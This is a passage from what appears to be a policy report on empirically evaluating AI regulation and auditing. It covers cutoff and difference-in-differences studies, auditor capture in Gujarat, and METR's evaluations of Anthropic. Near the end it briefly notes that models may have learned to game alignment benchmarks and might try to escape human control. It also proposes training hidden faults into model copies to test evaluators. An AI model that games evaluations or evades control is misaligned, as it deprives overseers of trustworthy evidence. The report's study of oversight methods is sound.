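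The main estimate applies only to workplaces near the cutoff, which was at about the 85th percentile of case rates, so it doesn't measure the effect of inspections at average workplaces or at the most dangerous ones. Researchers can use one cutoff to study several outcomes. *Helping Nurses or Hurting Patients* (2018) uses the same OSHA cutoff to study how inspections of nursing homes affect quality of care and productivity as well as staff safety.

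### Comparing changes over time

When a rule has no useful cutoff, researchers can compare the change in a place that adopts it with the change in a place that doesn't. Economists call this difference-in-differences. Suppose one country starts to require audits of tenant-screening software and its neighbour doesn't. Wrongful rejections fall from 50 to 35 per 1,000 applicants in the first country and from 40 to 32 in the second. The estimate is

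(35 − 50) − (32 − 40) = −15 + 8 = −7

The method assumes that without the audits, wrongful rejections in the first country would also have fallen by 8. This assumption, called parallel trends, doesn't require the countries to start at the same level.

That assumption depends on the scale. Rejections in the neighbour fell by 8 per 1,000, which is also a fall of 20%. If better software would have cut rejections by 20% in both countries, the first country would have fallen to 40 per 1,000 without audits, and the estimated effect of audits would be −5 instead of −7. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results, especially if the two places start far apart.

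The usual check is to compare trends before the law. If rejections rose and fell together in the two countries for several years, it's more plausible that they would have continued to do so without the law. But similar earlier trends can't rule out the effect of another event at the same time as the law, such as a large vendor's collapse in one country. Short or noisy records also make it easy to miss a difference in trends.

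Two problems are especially likely with AI. Vendors may improve their products before the law starts, so a before-and-after comparison would understate its effect. They may also sell the same improved version in both countries, which would hide the law's effect just as a shared vendor can hide the effect of inspecting hospitals. A researcher should find out whether vendors supply different versions to the two countries before treating the neighbouring one as unregulated.

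### State laws on AI election content

Between 2019 and 2025, 26 US states passed laws on AI-generated content in elections. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) used these laws for a difference-in-differences study, *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*. They identified 12,977 candidates who ran between 2023 and 2025, collected the campaign websites, emails and X posts they could find, and used detection software to estimate how much of the text and images came from AI. The software flagged about 6.5% of the content.

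In one analysis, candidates subject to labeling laws used about 6% more AI content than candidates with no such law, and candidates subject to prohibitions used about 15% more. States where campaigns use more AI may be more likely to regulate it, so these figures don't show that the laws increased AI use. To address this, the researchers also compared changes within states with changes elsewhere, using a regression that removes each state's average level and each year's national average. This analysis included 14 states whose legal status changed during the period. It covered 7,175 candidates, after excluding the roughly 45% for whom the researchers had no usable content.

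The laws made no detectable difference overall. The estimate was a fall of 0.018 on a scale from roughly 0 (no AI content) to 1 (all AI content), with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.059 to a rise of 0.023. Among federal candidates, the fall was 0.035 and statistically significant. The researchers call this difference modest and say it isn't evidence that the laws changed anyone's behaviour.

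They are right to be cautious. The average campaign for the US House scored only 0.062 in 2024, so a fall of 0.035 would be a reduction of more than half, surprisingly large for laws that cover so little of what campaigns publish. A state also helps to estimate the effect only if it has candidates from both before and after its law, but 938 of the 956 federal candidates in the dataset ran in 2024. The estimate must therefore depend heavily on the other 18, who ran in a few special elections, and the confidence interval probably understates the uncertainty. The paper also reports no test of whether trends were parallel before the laws.

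The regression may have another weakness, because it compares states that adopted a law later with some states that already had one. If the effects of the older laws appear gradually, outcomes in the comparison states are still changing because of those laws. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing new adopters only with states that have no law yet.

Even with perfect data, the study would reveal little about whether the laws work, because what it measured doesn't match what the laws target. Most of the laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, such as a fake video of an opponent, and many apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election. The study left out video but counted all other AI content, including a harmless biography that a chatbot had polished. Only two states prohibited the content outright, and neither changed status during the study. The estimates therefore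 come entirely from laws that require labels, and a campaign could obey those without using less AI.

If AI produces 6% of a campaign's content and 2% of that AI content is deceptive, a law that halved the deceptive content would lower the campaign's score from 0.06 to 0.0594. The confidence interval is more than 100 times as wide as that change, so the study couldn't have detected it. A law might also reduce ordinary AI content if campaigns feared that labels would put voters off, but that side effect would be a poor way to judge the laws. A better outcome to measure would be the number of deceptive, unlabelled items that voters saw during the period each law covers. People who didn't know which state an item came from could judge whether it was deceptive.

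### Companies named in a public audit

A difference-in-differences estimate needs before and after figures for both groups. The best-known study of a public AI audit, Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* (2019), has no "before" figure for its comparison group. The Gender Shades audit, published in 2018, named Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii because their software was much worse at classifying the gender of darker-skinned women than of lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* tested those three companies again and added two that the audit hadn't named.

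| Company | Named in the audit? | Error gap, May 2017 | Error gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 points |

The error gap is the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest error rates. The named companies improved a great deal and mostly ended up well ahead of the others. But nobody had tested Kairos or Amazon in 2017, so we can't tell how much they improved over the same period. If Amazon's gap had been 50 points in 2017, it would have narrowed by about as much as IBM's. Kairos also responded publicly to the audit, so the audit affected it too.

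Later results strengthen the case that naming a company matters. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) retested Amazon in October 2019, after a public audit had named it too and it had released a new version. Its gap for gender had fallen to 0.5 points, while Clarifai, which no earlier public audit had tested on this task, had a gap of 19.1 points. The researchers used different photographs from those in the first tests, so the new figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, general progress in the industry can't easily explain why Amazon improved after its own audit while Clarifai lagged behind.

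The improvement was narrow, however. When the same software guessed people's ages, the gaps at Microsoft and Amazon were about 29 points. Age is harder to guess, and nobody had measured these gaps before the audits, but the contrast suggests that companies mainly fix what auditors test. A study of audits should include some tasks that the auditors don't test.

### Germany's hate speech law

Researchers have judged at least one digital rule by its effect on real-world harm. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took effect in October 2017, with penalties from January 2018. The law set fines of up to €50 million for social media platforms that failed to promptly remove hateful posts reported by users. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) examines whether the law reduced attacks on refugees.

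The law covered all of Germany at once, so the researchers compared municipalities where the far-right party AfD had many Facebook followers with municipalities where it had few. A law against online hate should have more effect where more people see such hate. After the law, attacks fell by an extra 1% for each additional standard deviation in AfD followers per person. Before the law, attacks had followed similar trends in both groups. The estimated effect was twice as large for attacks with several perpetrators as for attacks by one person, which suggests that the law made it harder to organise attacks online.

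A major strength is that the platforms had no control over the outcome data. Two refugee-support organisations compiled the list of attacks, and about three-quarters of the information came from police records. The main weakness is that attacks had peaked around the start of 2016 and were already much less frequent when the law took effect. If places with many AfD followers had more attacks at the peak, attacks there could have fallen more even without the law. Jiménez Durán and colleagues made many adjustments and think the end of the refugee crisis is unlikely to explain the result, but an effect this small could be sensitive to a modest difference in trends.

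Comparing municipalities by exposure also can't give the law's total effect, because any benefit that every municipality shared cancels out. To estimate the total, the researchers built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of 21 other countries that had followed a similar path to Germany before the law. After the law, Germany had 0.03 fewer hate crimes per 10,000 people each year than this mix, or about 250 fewer a year nationwide. For Germany, they counted only violent hate crimes, because the law could have changed how many people reported online hate speech. The estimate is uncertain because it relies on one treated country and on crime records that differ between countries.

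Their findings about online behaviour show how the choice of comparison group can inflate an estimated effect. Tweets about refugees became 19% less toxic among users whose earlier tweets had been the most toxic, but only 5% less toxic among AfD followers. Because the first group was chosen for its past toxicity, regression to the mean would have produced some of that fall even without a law. Following the AfD is a more stable trait, so the 5% is probably a better estimate of the law's effect. The researchers also cite Andres and Slivko (2021), who compared Germany with Austria and found a fall of about 2.5% in the volume of hateful tweets about migration and religion.

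### Thresholds in AI law

Regression discontinuity is unlikely to work at either the training compute threshold or the revenue threshold in New York's RAISE Act, because only a handful of developers train frontier models. Li and Singleton had about 26,000 observations close to their cutoff and still got an imprecise answer. A later section covers methods for studying so few developers.

AI developers can also know the threshold in advance and choose which side of it to be on. Employers reported their injury rates to OSHA before they knew the cutoff, but a developer can plan a training run that stops just short of the Act's 10^26 operations. Revenue is harder to adjust, though a company might train its models in a smaller subsidiary if the law allowed it. If researchers would normally expect 10 models just below the compute threshold and 10 just above it, but found 18 and 2, they couldn't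 fairly compare the two groups. They would still have learned that developers were avoiding the law.

Cutoffs are more promising for the thousands of organisations that use AI. A regulator could collect data on complaints and test failures, give each firm a risk score, and only then decide how high a score leads to an inspection. Firms couldn't aim to score just below the cutoff, and the regulator could still inspect the riskiest ones. The cutoff shouldn't coincide with another legal threshold. If employers with 50 or more staff already face extra employment rules, for example, researchers couldn't separate the effects of those rules from the effects of an AI rule that also starts at 50.

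The regulator should also record the exact score it used for each firm and any exceptions officials made. If it can inspect only some of the firms above the cutoff, it could choose among them by lottery, as OSHA did. Researchers could then check whether comparisons based on the cutoff and on the lottery produced similar results.

### Start dates in AI law

The European Union's postponed duties for high-risk AI systems are probably the best opportunity for a difference-in-differences study. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems such as those that screen job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Researchers have almost a year to measure how the first group performs before its duties start, and 20 months for the second.

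None of the available comparison groups is ideal. The duties apply to hiring software eight months before they apply to medical devices, but the two could easily improve at different rates for other reasons. Comparing hiring software in the EU with hiring software in Britain or Switzerland makes more sense, although vendors may give customers everywhere the same update. Researchers could also compare high-risk systems with similar ones that fall just outside the legal definition, but vendors may redesign or relabel products to escape the duties. Using several of these comparisons would be best because they have different weaknesses, and the finding would be much more credible if they all gave similar results.

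For hiring software, researchers could send the same secret set of fictitious applications to a fixed sample of employers in the EU and Britain every three months. If they began in January 2027, they would have four measurements before the duties start, enough to detect a large difference in trends but not a small one. They should keep employers that stop using AI in the sample and continue testing for several years.

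The baseline will partly reflect the law's influence. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and the amendment that postponed them came into force only six days before that, so some companies had presumably already prepared. Researchers should ask each company when it made changes because of the Act. They could also test now whether companies that had finished preparing by July 2026 keep their precautions when the deadline moves.

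Enforcement may also lag behind the law. NetzDG became law three months before companies could be fined, and Kenya's inspectors took much longer than planned to complete their visits. A study might find no change in early 2028 only because no authority had begun to check. Researchers should record when each country's authority opens its first investigations and imposes its first fines, and decide in advance whether they are measuring the effect of the legal duty or of its enforcement.

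## Testing whether auditors report the truth

A law that requires audits of the right firms from a known date can still fail if auditors hide what they find. If an auditor passes a faulty system, the regulator has no reason to act and the firm has no reason to repair it. False reports can also ruin a study of the law's effect, for the same reason that changes in incident reporting can. If a new rule makes auditors more honest, they will report more faults even if the systems they audit stay the same.

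### Capture and honest error

In most audit markets, a firm chooses its auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to rehire the auditor. Suppose an auditor charges a client $30,000 a year and hopes to keep it for four more years. Reporting a serious fault puts $120,000 of future fees at risk. If the regulator catches one false report in a hundred and the penalty is $500,000, hiding the fault costs the auditor only $5,000 on average. Other firms may also prefer an auditor with a reputation for leniency.

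Capture occurs when auditors skew their findings toward the interests of the firm they audit. It can happen without a bribe or even a deliberate lie. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier work suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

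Honest auditors make mistakes, but their mistakes don't usually favour the client. Suppose four hiring tools each reject 10% of qualified applicants. Auditor A reports rates of 7%, 13%, 8% and 12%, and Auditor B reports 7%, 8%, 7% and 8%. Both auditors are off by an average of 2.5 percentage points. Auditor A's errors cancel out, while all of Auditor B's errors make the tools look better than they are.

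Auditor B's low readings could come from a badly designed test rather than dishonesty. Such a test would give low readings for every client, no matter who paid the auditor. So if the readings rise when clients can no longer hire and fire the auditor, the test doesn't explain the earlier low readings.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of its more polluting factories since 1996, when the state's High Court created the system because government inspections seemed to be failing. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures pollutants in its air and waste water, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could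 decertify auditors for inaccurate reports.

The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told Duflo and her co-authors that the audit system produced unreliable information. The regulator barely read the reports because it thought they were inaccurate. Industry groups then asked the court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator didn't follow them up.

The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system at 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery placed about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

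- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These repeats are called back-checks. The auditors knew the probability but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
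- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at a sample of these plants. Their auditors had no warning that this could happen, and the results didn't affect their pay.

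These back-checks showed that the ordinary system was largely corrupt. For particulates, an air pollutant with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit and that 73% of plants were in the narrow band between 75% and 100% of it. In the back-checks, only 19% of plants were in that band and 59% were above the limit. The auditors had apparently made up numbers that were low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

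The new rules made the reports much more accurate. The table combines all the pollutants, and the right-hand column is based on the researchers' estimates of how much the new rules changed each figure.

| How far reports differed from back-checks | Plant chose and paid its auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Extra readings reported as within the limit | 29 percentage points | 5 points |
| Extra readings reported as just under the limit | 27 points | 9 points |
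| Average reading, in standard deviations | 0.30 too low | 0.09 too low |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The original gap between audits and back-checks could have arisen even with honest auditors, because plants knew the audit dates in advance but not the back-check dates, and could have run their filters only for the auditor. This probably explains little of the gap, because plants under the new rules also knew the audit dates, and most of the gap disappeared at those plants.

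### The same auditor under two systems

Audit firms reported differently depending on who chose and paid them, so the change in reports did not come only from the new system attracting better auditors. Some firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that readings under the new rules were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance, compared with 15 points across all auditors.

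This comparison also makes other explanations unlikely. A firm with faulty equipment would get bad readings at every plant it audited. A firm that became more careful because researchers were watching it, or that spent its higher fees on better staff, should have improved at every plant too.

The evidence is weaker when the researchers compare each firm's reports with back-checks. The improvement is then 0.15 standard deviations, which could be due to chance (p = 0.12). But dirtier plants can't explain why reported pollution was higher under the new rules, because later measurements showed that actual pollution was lower.

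### What happened to pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including plants that had never submitted an audit report. Including those plants matters because around 30% of plants submitted no report in a given year, and the worst polluters had the most reason not to submit one.

Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.41. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The estimate for air pollution was small and could easily be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contribute to the result. Limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, which is still statistically significant.

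The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Almost all of the fall in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which became cleaner but still exceeded the limit, so an evaluator who looked only at compliance would have missed the improvement.

The regulator's penalties explain this pattern. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Honest auditors raise the chance of getting caught, which matters most to a plant that faces a large penalty. If the regulator had never punished anyone, more truthful reports would probably have changed very little.

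Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They warn that the effects might fade after the two years they studied, for example if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

### Why nobody knows which reform worked

Every plant under the new rules got all four parts of the package, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Testing each part with its own lottery would have required more plants.

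The exception is the bonus for accuracy, which started a year after the other reforms. Reported pollution under the new rules had been falling during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The comparison group had no similar jump. This suggests that the bonus made reports more honest, but its start date wasn't chosen at random, so something else that changed at the new year could have contributed.

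The parts may also depend on one another. Without back-checks, a well-paid auditor could still take a bribe. With back-checks alone, firms could still hire the most lenient auditor they could find. Assigning auditors at random would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking readings. So a government that copies only one part of the Gujarat reform shouldn't expect an 80% fall in false reports.

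The experiment is good evidence against relying on formal safeguards alone. Gujarat already had certification, limits on workload, compulsory rotation and the threat of being struck off, but auditors still filed false reports on a large scale.

### How to measure an auditor's bias

A regulator can measure bias by having a second team measure the same thing and calculating

signed gap = auditor's reading − back-check reading

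A negative gap means the auditor reported less pollution, or a lower error rate, than the second team found. The average of the signed gaps measures the auditor's bias. The average size of the gaps, ignoring the sign, measures how inaccurate the auditor is.

One large gap is weak evidence of false reporting, because pollution changes from day to day. Suppose an auditor's gaps typically vary by one standard deviation. The average of 25 back-checks then has a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations, so a bias of 0.3, like the one in Gujarat, would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 100 back-checks, the standard error falls to 0.1 and the bias would be clear. A regulator with few back-checks per auditor can therefore pool them to learn whether auditors in general are biased, well before it has enough to fairly accuse any one auditor.

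Basing pay on the signed average can create a loophole. Gujarat's bonus formula averaged signed gaps across pollutants, so an auditor could have understated one pollutant, overstated another and still looked accurate. Basing the bonus on the size of each gap, regardless of sign, would be safer.

Back-checkers need to be independent of the auditors as well as the firms. The colleges in Gujarat had certificates for a different class of plant, so they could never compete for the auditors' clients. Ideally, back-checkers also take their readings without knowing what the auditor reported.

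Even without a second team, a regulator can look for bunching, an unusual number of results just inside the limit. Bunching can occur without fraud, because a firm may spend just enough to pass or officials may have set the limit at a level most firms already met. In Gujarat, back-checks ruled out both explanations because the true readings didn't bunch. Bunching by itself is therefore weak evidence of fraud, but it is a good reason to order back-checks.

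A low audit fee may be a warning sign that costs even less to check. Plants in the comparison group that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees on average, whereas a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the required readings. An AI regulator could ask auditors for their fees, staff hours and test logs, and investigate any audit whose fee wouldn't cover the wages of the people needed to do it.

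### When public inspectors disagree

A public inspector has no client to lose, but the findings can still depend on who visits and when. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) found that food-safety inspectors cited fewer violations as their working day went on, and more after inspecting a place with poor compliance. Both patterns can occur without any wish to help the business, so making inspectors more independent wouldn't fix them.

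Daniel Ho's *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017) reports a randomised trial of one possible remedy at the health department for Seattle and King County. Half of the food inspectors took part in peer review, in which pairs visited the same restaurant, scored it separately and then discussed their differences. The pairs often disagreed about identical conditions. Inspectors in the peer-review group later recorded more violations when they worked alone, and their results seemed to become more consistent. The trial didn't test whether fewer people got food poisoning, and inspectors who agree can all miss the same problem.

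Inconsistent inspectors can distort a study of inspection's effects if different people measure outcomes at inspected and uninspected firms. Suppose AI tools have the same faults in both groups, but the official who measures faults at the inspected firms is stricter. Inspection will appear to have made the tools worse. Researchers can prevent this by randomly assigning the officials who measure outcomes across both groups and not telling them which firms the regulator inspected.

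### Who controls what AI evaluators see and publish

Evaluators of frontier AI models may depend on developers for access even if they take no money from them. METR, for example, is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic for its most detailed study of the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

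METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes METR's conclusions but omits more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

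Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had made a broader version of this argument. Some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so Anthropic gives evaluators deep access and lets them share evidence and conclusions. This makes sense in principle, since details of how Anthropic speeds up its research would be useful to competitors. But outsiders can't check whether a particular redaction was necessary without seeing what it removed.

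Mowshowitz (2026) suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report implies the unpublished case is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert who saw all of it might have reached a different conclusion.

METR has been unusually open about how its dependence on companies for access affects its work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But each could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the release of its non-public information. METR acknowledges that it allowed silent withdrawal partly because it needed good relationships with the companies,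 and that this need also influenced some smaller judgements, such as how hard to resist redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment.

Companies that withdraw from an assessment without public notice can bias its results, even if the evaluator reports everything else truthfully. Suppose six companies join and the two with the worst results leave. An accurate report on the other four will make the industry look safer than it is.

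Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the independence rules for accountants.

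However, METR's record is hard to reconcile with simple capture. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It criticised the sample size, questions and framing of the survey behind the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

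The same review revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. A single figure just under a round number can't show bunching like that in Gujarat, and Anthropic also believed that its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

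These criticisms show that METR is willing to contradict Anthropic in public, but not how much more critical it would be if it had a legal right of access that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. Measuring that difference would require a comparison like the one in Gujarat, with the same evaluators working under both arrangements.

### Proposed safeguards

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a private auditing industry with deep access to developers' confidential information. Audits would cover both individual models and whole companies, including security, internal use of AI and how managers make safety decisions. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest, AAL-1, matches the best of current practice and would be the starting point for frontier AI generally. AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more access and less reliance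 on the company's word. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues think that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

These levels describe how well an auditor can detect a dishonest company, but they don't directly measure whether the auditor is honest. To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on payments from the companies they audit. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies, could revoke an auditor's accreditation. If publishing a full report would be dangerous, the public could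 get a redacted version, while directors and sometimes regulators got the full one.

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, has a narrower standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations.

The Gujarat results suggest that payment reform and the auditor of auditors are the most important of these proposals. Accreditation, disclosure and waiting periods may help, but Gujarat's certificates and rotation rules failed while plants still chose and paid their auditors. An auditor of auditors would probably need to repeat some tests itself, because a review of paperwork wouldn't have exposed invented readings that looked normal. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits, which is a reason to test the proposals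 rather than dismiss them.

### A trial for AI auditors

It would be easiest to begin with ordinary AI products, which have many vendors. Suppose a law requires yearly audits of 400 AI tools that help clinics decide which patients to see first. A regulator could use a lottery to create four groups of 100:

| | No back-checks during the year | 20% chance of a back-check |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor chooses and pays | Group 1 | Group 2 |
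| Regulator assigns an auditor and pays from a common fund | Group 3 | Group 4 |

At the end of the year, a second team would repeat a random sample of audits in all four groups without warning the auditors. Suppose it finds that auditors wrongly passed 30% of tools in Group 1, 25% in Group 2, 24% in Group 3 and 8% in Group 4. Back-checks alone would have cut the rate of false passes by 5 percentage points, independent assignment alone by 6, and the two together by 22. That would confirm the suspicion that the reforms depend on each other, a possibility the Gujarat experiment couldn't test. Detecting this takes many more audits than measuring the effect of a single package, so an experiment in a smaller market might have to compare only Groups 1 and 4.

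The end-of-year checks should take place close together. Duflo and colleagues found tentative signs that an audit firm reported more accurately for its other comparison plants after a surprise back-check at one of them. If the checks took months, auditors in Group 1 would learn about them and start to behave like those in Group 2.

The regulator would also need the power to act on a bad report, or the trial might produce honest audits that lead to no repairs. Researchers should measure harm to patients for all 400 tools, including any whose vendors fail to submit an audit. A similar trial could be run on New York City's bias audits of hiring tools, which are discussed in a later section.

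### Why frontier models are harder

Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model in depth, and few companies build one. Running 500 tests with three evaluators would reveal a lot about those three but little about how evaluators in general respond to a change in payment or access. Frequent reassignment is also inefficient when a new evaluator needs months to understand a company. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex audits with high start-up costs, such as audits of large companies' accounts.

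Frontier models also change quickly. The median back-check in Gujarat came 10 days after the audit, but a developer might alter its model or safeguards several times in that time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. For a back-check to be fair, the developer would have to keep an exact copy of what the evaluator tested, including the model's instructions, tools and safety filters.

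A back-check requires a second team to see the evidence, but the evidence can stay confidential. A developer could admit two evaluators under the same confidentiality agreement. Each would study the evidence and record a conclusion before learning what the other had found. They could then publish how far they agreed without revealing the evidence. Somebody other than the developer would have to choose the second evaluator for this to be a real check.

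The lack of an agreed measure may be the hardest problem. Auditors and back-checkers in Gujarat used the same standard procedures, so a consistent gap between their results was suspicious. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but the models may have learned in training to game those tests. Two honest evaluators could easily disagree about such a risk, so a gap between their results wouldn't be evidence of capture.

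One way to test whether evaluators report the truth is to plant faults for them to find. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) to secretly change what a monitor measures and see whether the monitor reports the change. This could be quite practical in AI. A regulator could take a model whose weights are public, train a hidden fault into some copies, and send them to evaluators as ordinary assignments. An evaluator who didn't report the fault might have lacked the skill to find it, so the regulator should also examine the test logs. A fault that appears in the logs but not in the report would suggest that the evaluator had suppressed it.

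For real frontier models, evaluators could deposit a sealed copy of their findings with a regulator before the developer sees a draft. The regulator could later compare it with the published report. Suppose the sealed copy contains 20 findings that reflect badly on the developer and 20 that reflect well, and the published report omits 10 of the bad ones and 2 of the good ones. The developer might have legitimate reasons for this, because describing a security flaw publicly is more dangerous than describing a strength. Reviewers who don't know which findings were removed could therefore rate how sensitive each one is. If the developer was much more likely to remove bad findings than equally sensitive good ones, that would be strong evidence that it made the redactions partly to protect its reputation.

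## Finding out whether behaviour changes only under observation

An auditor can accurately report that a factory is clean on the day of the visit, even if it is filthy for the rest of the year. If firms behave well only while someone is watching, a regime can improve all the behaviour its inspectors see without improving the rest. A study that relies on the regime's own observations will then make the regime look successful.

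Imagine a group of clinics that use AI to decide which patients are urgent, with nurses who are supposed to check each decision. Without inspections, the clinics make 10 dangerous errors per 1,000 patients. Inspectors come on 5 of the 250 working days in a year. The nurses check carefully on those days and errors fall to 4, but nothing changes on the other 245 days. The inspectors' records show a fall of 60%, while the average over the year falls by 1.2%:

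(5 × 4 + 245 × 10) ÷ 250 = 9.88 errors per 1,000 patients

Choosing the clinics by lottery wouldn't fix this, because the mistake lies in when the researchers measure.

But a difference between watched and unwatched days doesn't prove that inspections are useless. If errors had fallen to 4 on inspection days and to 7 on the others, the inspectors would still have overstated the improvement, but the real fall would have been about 31%. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to find out what happens while the inspectors are away.

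### Clean air one day in six

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) monitors fine particles in the air to decide whether each county meets national limits. A county that fails faces tighter controls on its factories, and its government can lose federal highway money. Many monitoring sites take a reading only every sixth day, which costs about $21,000 a year per site instead of $41,000 for daily readings. The EPA publishes the dates for the whole year in advance.

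Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to measure pollution on the other five days at 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. It stayed flat through the five unmonitored days and dropped on the sixth. Hardly anything else that affects air quality follows a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the obvious explanation.

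Zou's other tests strongly support that explanation. There was no gap near sites that took readings every day, or near more than 800 sites that measured other hazardous pollutants, mostly on the same six-day schedule, but had no legal limit to enforce. At 490 sites that closed during the period, the gap was about 2.1% before closure and disappeared afterwards. Pollution rose on what would have been monitoring days and hardly changed on the rest, so polluters had been cutting back on monitored days without making up for it on the others.

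The average gap of 1.6% is small, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. But the gap exceeded 7% after months when a county's pollution was above the annual limit, and it was close to zero after months of clean air. With a gap of 7%, readings from every sixth day would understate the true average by about 5.5%. A county with a true average of 15.5 micrograms per cubic metre would record about 14.6 and meet the limit of 15. This calculation assumes that the gap persists and that pollution at ground level changes in proportion to the satellite measure, which covers the whole column of air above a site.

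Individual factories rarely know how close their county is to the limit, so Zou looked for signs that local governments were involved. Many of them issue public warnings that ask people to drive less and save energy when the air is bad. They were 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. The extra warnings make up about 100 of the 6,232 in the data, too few to explain the whole gap, but some people got health warnings because of the monitoring calendar.

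Local governments also run many of the monitors, and a monitor that is switched off records no violations. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether more than 1,300 monitors tended to shut down when local governments had forecast bad air, and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of suspicious monitors. An evaluator of AI oversight should therefore check whether missing logs and postponed tests become more common when the results are likely to be bad.

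### Visits without warning

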